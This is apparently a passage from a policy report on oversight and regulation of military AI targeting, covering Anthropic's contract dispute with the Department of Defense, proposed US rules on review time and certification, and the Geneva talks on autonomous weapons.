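The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, another group in Congress, took up the subject on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and the ethicist Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, they warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions that AI shapes.

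The commission has a Democratic and a Republican co-chair but does not write legislation, so its influence depends on persuading other members of Congress. It added several documents to the record, including Abraham's investigation of Lavender and an August *New York Times* report about a drone guided entirely by AI that killed three Ukrainians.

Human Rights Watch has also asked governments to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. This request would be easier to meet than the moratorium it wants on AI as a basis for targeting. After Minab, even members of Congress had to ask the department whether AI had contributed. If every target folder had to record which software handled it, investigators could answer that question within hours without publishing anything secret.

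### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic wanted its contract to keep restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models, including one on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered the models too unreliable. The Department of Defense insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Department rejected the company's safeguards, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and signed a contract with OpenAI.

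Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. In May, Lyngaas described an ongoing "messy legal battle" and reported that Hegseth had called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic".

The department's position has a reasonable basis. Commanders answer for their decisions under the law of war, whereas a company's executives don't, and a force cannot base its plans on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during a war. Central Command was still using Claude when the attack on Iran began on 28 February, which shows how hard it is to replace a model at short notice. But "any lawful use" is a weak assurance when the law leaves so much open. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the fight was about how fast to "run with scissors", and that the department had chosen to go at full speed.

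The dispute also had little to do with the military's reported use of Claude to sift intelligence and suggest targets for people to approve. That use is decision support, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have restricted, so Anthropic could have won the argument without adding any checks on the targets in Iran. A limit aimed at that use would have required each target to be supported by evidence that did not come from the model.

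Other companies took over some of the work. According to the sworn statement about 2,000 targets in 96 hours, which came from a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven's workflows. The department can therefore turn to another supplier when one objects to a use, so even a well-drafted condition gives civilians little protection if only one company demands it.

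### What a supplier can still check

The White House has since tried to prevent a repeat of the dispute. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum of 5 June requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

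A supplier that only asked for more testing should be safe, because rigorous testing is one of those policies, but a supplier that insisted on a right to switch off its model would not be. The phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague enough that a cautious company might avoid raising any objections, including useful ones about a model's reliability.

The ban on modifications could also slow repairs. If a company discovered that its model often mistranslated one dialect, it could warn the department and offer a new version, but it could not withdraw the faulty one itself. The department would have to install the correction and look for reports that already contained the mistake. The ban protects a unit from a sudden change during an operation, but repairs would depend on someone in the department being responsible for acting on the company's warning.

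Once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier can verify very little unless the department allows it. Before delivery, the supplier can test the model, document its weaknesses and train it to refuse certain requests. After delivery, it would need to see the prompts, the outputs and the results of strikes, all of which the government holds. Employees with security clearances might see some of this evidence, but they could not disclose it. The supplier therefore has to rely largely on trust that the government will keep a promise not to use the model in autonomous weapons.

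An independent inspector with access to the logs could check such a promise, and so could a congressional committee. An executive order of 20 November will make the committee's work harder. According to Crowell & Moring, federal contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that either considers privileged. If Smith's committee asked a supplier what its software had recommended on the first day of the war, the administration would learn at once and could try to limit the answer.

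### Five seconds and a certificate

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed two rules for Congress to enact. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force, and AI systems would need a certificate before the department awarded a contract.

The group bases the five seconds on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, they cannot form even a minimal picture. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

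Five seconds is very short for judging a target. A driver needs to understand a road that is in plain view, but an analyst may need to find out who is inside a building. The group's own example also counts against its proposed five-second minimum. In one of the Patriot accidents in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds, which the group concludes is too little time for an operator to exercise real control.

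The rule would hardly have affected the practices that caused most concern. The officers who described Lavender said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, four times the minimum. If the rule applied to target approvals, one person could comply for 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes:

$$1{,}000 \times 5 \text{ seconds} = 5{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 83 \text{ minutes}$$

But the group wrote the rule for autonomous engagements, where there may otherwise be no human decision at all. The rule would have a real effect there, because a weapon that waits for a person's decision no longer chooses targets alone. Congress would have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon then fires, the operator has only a brief chance to object, and failing to respond because of distraction would count as consent.

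More time doesn't help operators who misunderstand the system. After the first Patriot accident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they fired. A tactical director later ordered them to "ready" as a preparation, and the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the order would have this effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that operators need training and an interface that shows the basis for a recommendation, as well as time.

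Its second proposal is more promising for decision support. To win a contract, a company would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A standard model card would list gaps in the training data, known failures, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, and unsuitable uses. Maven illustrates the need for these disclosures. Its developers had trained its image recognition on data from the Middle East, so it performed poorly when the military used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine, until the developers added satellite images from there.

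The department's test manual already requires model cards as part of a test strategy, but the department may be able to waive that requirement. A statute would be harder to waive, and it would make companies reveal weaknesses while the government could still buy something else. The certificate would need to expire or apply only to a particular version, since companies replace their models within months. A strict explainability standard might also exclude every large language model, so Congress would have to decide whether it wanted that result or would accept a record of sources instead of an explanation.

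### Replacing the "human in the loop"

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop judging AI by whether a human is "in the loop" (deciding) or "on the loop" (supervising), the language officials most often use to reassure the public. He would instead apply meaningful human control, the standard many campaigners favour, to developing, selecting and attacking targets.

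He has four objections to the term "the loop". People disagree about where the loop begins and ends, and the term sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. It also draws attention away from earlier decisions, such as the choice of training data, and poorly describes the relationship between people and complex machines. He illustrates the first objection with adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car ahead.

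Official statements support his point. A department official told CNN in 2026 that a human had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. Two years earlier, Craig Martell, then the department's chief AI officer, had said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Both statements could be true if the speakers defined "the loop" differently. Chapa, who later testified at the September hearing, made a similar point in a 2024 essay that DiNapoli cites.

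DiNapoli argues that the department already applies meaningful human control in practice, though through scattered rules, so adopting the term would not be a radical change. His approach suits decision support because people can exercise control at several stages, including design, testing, target development and final approval. At Minab, for example, the best chance to correct the target came well before anyone approved the strike.

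The new term could become as meaningless as the old one, as the looser British use of it shows. DiNapoli therefore offers a baseline test for meaningful control. Most of the Senate bills do not define it, and Kelly's comes closest by listing what a commander must be able to understand.

### Testing for protected emblems

A narrower idea is to test whether targeting software recognises the red cross and other emblems that mark hospitals, ambulances and medical staff. None of the six Senate bills is known to require this specifically, though Schiff's tests with realistic civilian presence could include it.

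Such a test would be inexpensive and have clear right answers. Testers could show the software images of marked buildings and vehicles from different angles, in smoke, at night and with the emblem partly covered, and count how often it missed the emblem. They would need many images, since even with a perfect score on 300, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1%. They should also test what the software does after recognising an emblem, because recognition doesn't protect a building that stays on the target list.

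Passing the test would not show that a system can recognize protected places that are unmarked. The Minab school is not reported to have carried an emblem, and many clinics in war zones have none that a drone could see. As with the proposed check against public maps, a match should send the target to a person for review, but the lack of a match should not be treated as evidence that the target is unprotected.

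### When time is short

Military officers object that fixed minimums could lead to deaths. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for North America's air and missile defense, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance". Under this approach, people would still make the decisions that ethically belonged to them, with machines doing the rest.

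Missile defence is the clearest case for this view. If a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second, its crew has about 22 seconds to respond. A five-second wait would use almost a quarter of that time. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes the point by excluding such defences. It also acknowledges that jamming may cut a weapon off from human operators, but considers mistakes especially dangerous in those conditions because nobody can recall the weapon.

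A ten-minute check on a launcher preparing to fire at a city could allow the attack, so no single minimum review time would suit both that launcher and an office building. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command before Cooper, says he built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Even at that pace, staff can review fixed sites in the days before an attack, so the need for speed is a much weaker objection to a minimum for those sites. Congress could set a minimum for planned strikes on fixed sites and let a commander shorten it for a moving target or an imminent attack by recording the reason.

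## International commitments and the Geneva talks

Any rule Congress adopts will bind only US forces. Governments have made joint commitments on military AI, but those covering decision-support software are voluntary. The Geneva talks, which might produce a treaty, deal only with autonomous weapons.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It applies to military AI in general, including software that recommends targets. Three of its clauses bear directly on verification:

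- States should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should make sure that its critical safety features still work.
- They should train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce automation bias.
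- Their own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system.

Much of this wording follows the US Department of Defense's 2020 principles and has the same gaps. The declaration sets no limit on errors, doesn't require anyone to check individual outputs, and leaves auditing to employees of the ministry that wants the system. The training clause is the most useful one for targeting because it covers the people who approve a system's use. Before the Minab strike, such training could have corrected the reported belief that Maven would flag stale intelligence.

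### The summits on military AI

Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced further documents. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general "Call to Action". Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", under which relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. China attended but did not endorse it.

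At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the commitments, which include risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. The United States and China did not back them. The Blueprint's clause on outputs comes closest to requiring output checks, but an analyst who can trace an output may still approve a target without tracing it.

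Human Rights Watch considers these initiatives too abstract and warns that the language of "responsibility" could obscure what the law already requires. Its concern is reasonable, since the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is stricter than anything in the declaration. But the voluntary texts do add something on software testing, because the law of war contains little detail on it.

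### How the Geneva process works

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013, the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

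In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The group worked from a text that the chair revised repeatedly. The text follows what a CCW (2025) working paper calls a "two-tier" approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others.

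### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters in advance, so the Harpy would be covered even though people choose which radar signals it looks for.

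The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the chair added the clause on target parameters to address fears that the restored word would narrow the definition. Without that clause, a state could claim that its weapon was not autonomous because people had compiled the target profile before launch.

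Shortly before the group adopted the definition in September, the chair read out how it should be understood. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its targets from a whole category counts as autonomous.

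The second point closely matches the US directive, which also distinguishes a formation of tanks from a type of tank, but it doesn't resolve Tan's case of drones hunting for tanks that have scattered. The first point may make the Geneva definition broader. US officials can classify a homing missile as semi-autonomous because of its crew's tactics, whereas a test based on capability gives less weight to how careful the crew is.

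### Why decision support falls outside

The definition in the Geneva draft covers only systems that engage targets, so it excludes software that recommends a target to a person. The draft would not have applied to the Minab strike, for example, because people approved the school as a target before the missiles were launched. It would not apply to Lavender's lists either, as long as an officer decided whom to attack.

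Whether targeting software counts as part of an autonomous weapon depends on how a force connects it to other systems. The December text refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. If the software nominated targets and armed drones attacked them without human approval, the combination could qualify as an autonomous weapon. It probably would not qualify if an officer had to approve each target, even if the officer approved every one within seconds. A state could therefore avoid the new rules by requiring approval from an officer who has no real chance to check the targets.

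This exclusion also leaves out many of the situations in which automation bias is a concern. Under the draft, states should prevent and reduce that bias, but only for autonomous weapons, where nobody reviews the individual target. The clause would not cover an analyst who clicks "accept" on a list of targets.

### Human judgement and limits on use

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with the law. The table lists the measures states "should" take to achieve this, along with the main rule on testing.

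| Subject | December 2025 draft | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assessment | A responsible chain of command, including assessment of legal obligations by a human | The June version kept this phrase |
| Scale of the operation | Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The ICRC urged states to preserve the level of detail in the July version |
| Permitted targets | Use only within a defined perimeter and against "military objects" | The July version contained no restriction to objects that are military by nature |
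| Changes by the system | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Türkiye stated that the weapon may still act autonomously within authorised parameters |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | No change recorded in the September statements |
| Testing | Tests and evaluation, including realistic simulations | The July version added realistic and variable environments |

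The limits on duration and area contain no figures. They have to be tight enough for the commander to anticipate and control the effects, and governments could disagree about how tight that is as easily as reviewers could disagree about what counts as "appropriate" judgment under the US directive.

The wording on human control also shifted to "control and human judgment." According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said in September that it preferred the earlier phrase but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the new wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Campaigners had wanted "meaningful" control, and a side event that month, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

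The phrase about legal assessment by a human leaves open who must assess a particular target. For Sari it is enough that a person answers for the assessment, while the ICRC would have a person make it. For the Lieber Institute, Sari describes three ways to deal with duties that arise only after the weapon has found a target:

- The weapon returns control to an operator and supplies the sensor data needed to decide.
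- The weapon makes the assessment itself, which is widely thought to be beyond current systems when it involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage.
- The weapon breaks off whenever the attack would raise a question it cannot handle, such as expected damage to a civilian building.

Returning control lets a human operator check the target, though Sari calls it operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That objection has much more force for a fleeting target than for a building. Breaking off the attack is the least technically demanding option, but the weapon still has to detect a civilian or a civilian building.

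### Testing in the Geneva text

The draft would require states to understand what a weapon can and cannot do, by testing it and training operators and commanders. If a modification significantly affected how the weapon finds or attacks targets, states would have to review its legality again. By July the draft also required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and added requirements on traceability and explainability.

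Delegates at the September session debated how realistic the tests should be. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat because of algorithmic bias and the systems' other limits, and accepted an ICRC proposal to mention "representativeness". The word would matter in practice if states applied it to the base rate in the test data as well as to weather and terrain.

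The December draft sets no maximum error rate and names no outside body to examine the results. States may exchange information about legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. They must have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated the law, but need not publish the findings. Türkiye added its understanding that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

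States may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This prohibition creates the strongest incentive to test, because a state that had hardly tested a weapon would struggle to claim that it could anticipate those effects.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and closed in the early hours of 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

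Support for a treaty had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour at the conference. This majority was not enough because the conference decides by consensus.

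As a compromise, the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group has two years to develop it. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

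Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. That is accurate, but the parties will again need consensus to pursue such an instrument. The United States or Russia could accept the text in 2028 and still refuse to be bound by it.

### What the main parties want

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. But it asks states to add the two limits from its position paper: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature.

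The ICRC also considers the use of these weapons outside war. Police and armed groups could both acquire weapons that target people, although human rights law allows police to use such force only as a last resort. After the conference, the ICRC expressed regret over a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding instrument.

Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). In a March statement to the experts, the coalition argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It described the November result as a "watered-down mandate".

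The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. At the 2021 review conference, the US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text because it would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). Stern described Russia as traditionally unwilling to accept constraints in advance.

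Their argument is somewhat persuasive against the July draft. Many of its provisions restate the law of war, and the ICRC proposed its two additions partly so that the text would go further. The US directive already requires realistic tests, operator training and limits on time and area, so a binding version of those provisions might change little in American practice. The proposed ban on targeting people would add a clear limit that neither the directive nor existing law contains. It would also be easier to verify than "context-appropriate" control, because inspectors could check whether a weapon's target profiles include people.

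If the talks stall again, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. A campaigner suggested this in 2021, citing the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which willing states agreed on before urging others to join. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, but a treaty made that way would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined it.

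### The separate UN track on military AI

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, urging the Geneva parties to complete their work on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". It also adopted resolution 80/58, which covers AI in the military domain as a whole, so states can use it to discuss decision support. Resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 between governments and other participants, including campaign groups.

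Human Rights Watch's June briefing for these exchanges covers software that helps people choose targets and estimate civilian harm, but not autonomous weapons. It argues that armed forces are adopting this software faster than anyone can test it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but this is hard for probabilistic systems. Engineers instead test those systems with simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the ways they can fail. If nobody can explain how the software reached an output, the cause of a failure is also hard to find.

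The organisation rejects the idea that a force can field a system early and withdraw it if it performs badly. By then, people may have died in attacks whose planners did not know enough about the system to comply with the law. It adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, a problem Britain will face with its data from Ukraine.

Human Rights Watch's main proposal on testing is a process through which states would develop common good practices for system testing, risk forecasting, legal reviews, auditing and reviews after attacks. It also proposes that states explain in their own doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI. Alongside these proposals, it calls for a moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions. Forces that already depend on such software are unlikely to accept a moratorium.

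The process on good practices has better prospects because it needs no treaty and would not require states to reveal their targets. States could start by agreeing to report a system's precision together with the base rate in the test data, so that an ally could judge whether that precision would hold elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch also wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within the "cognitive capacities" of their users. It doesn't say how to measure that limit, but testers could do so by planting false targets in exercises and steadily raising the pace.
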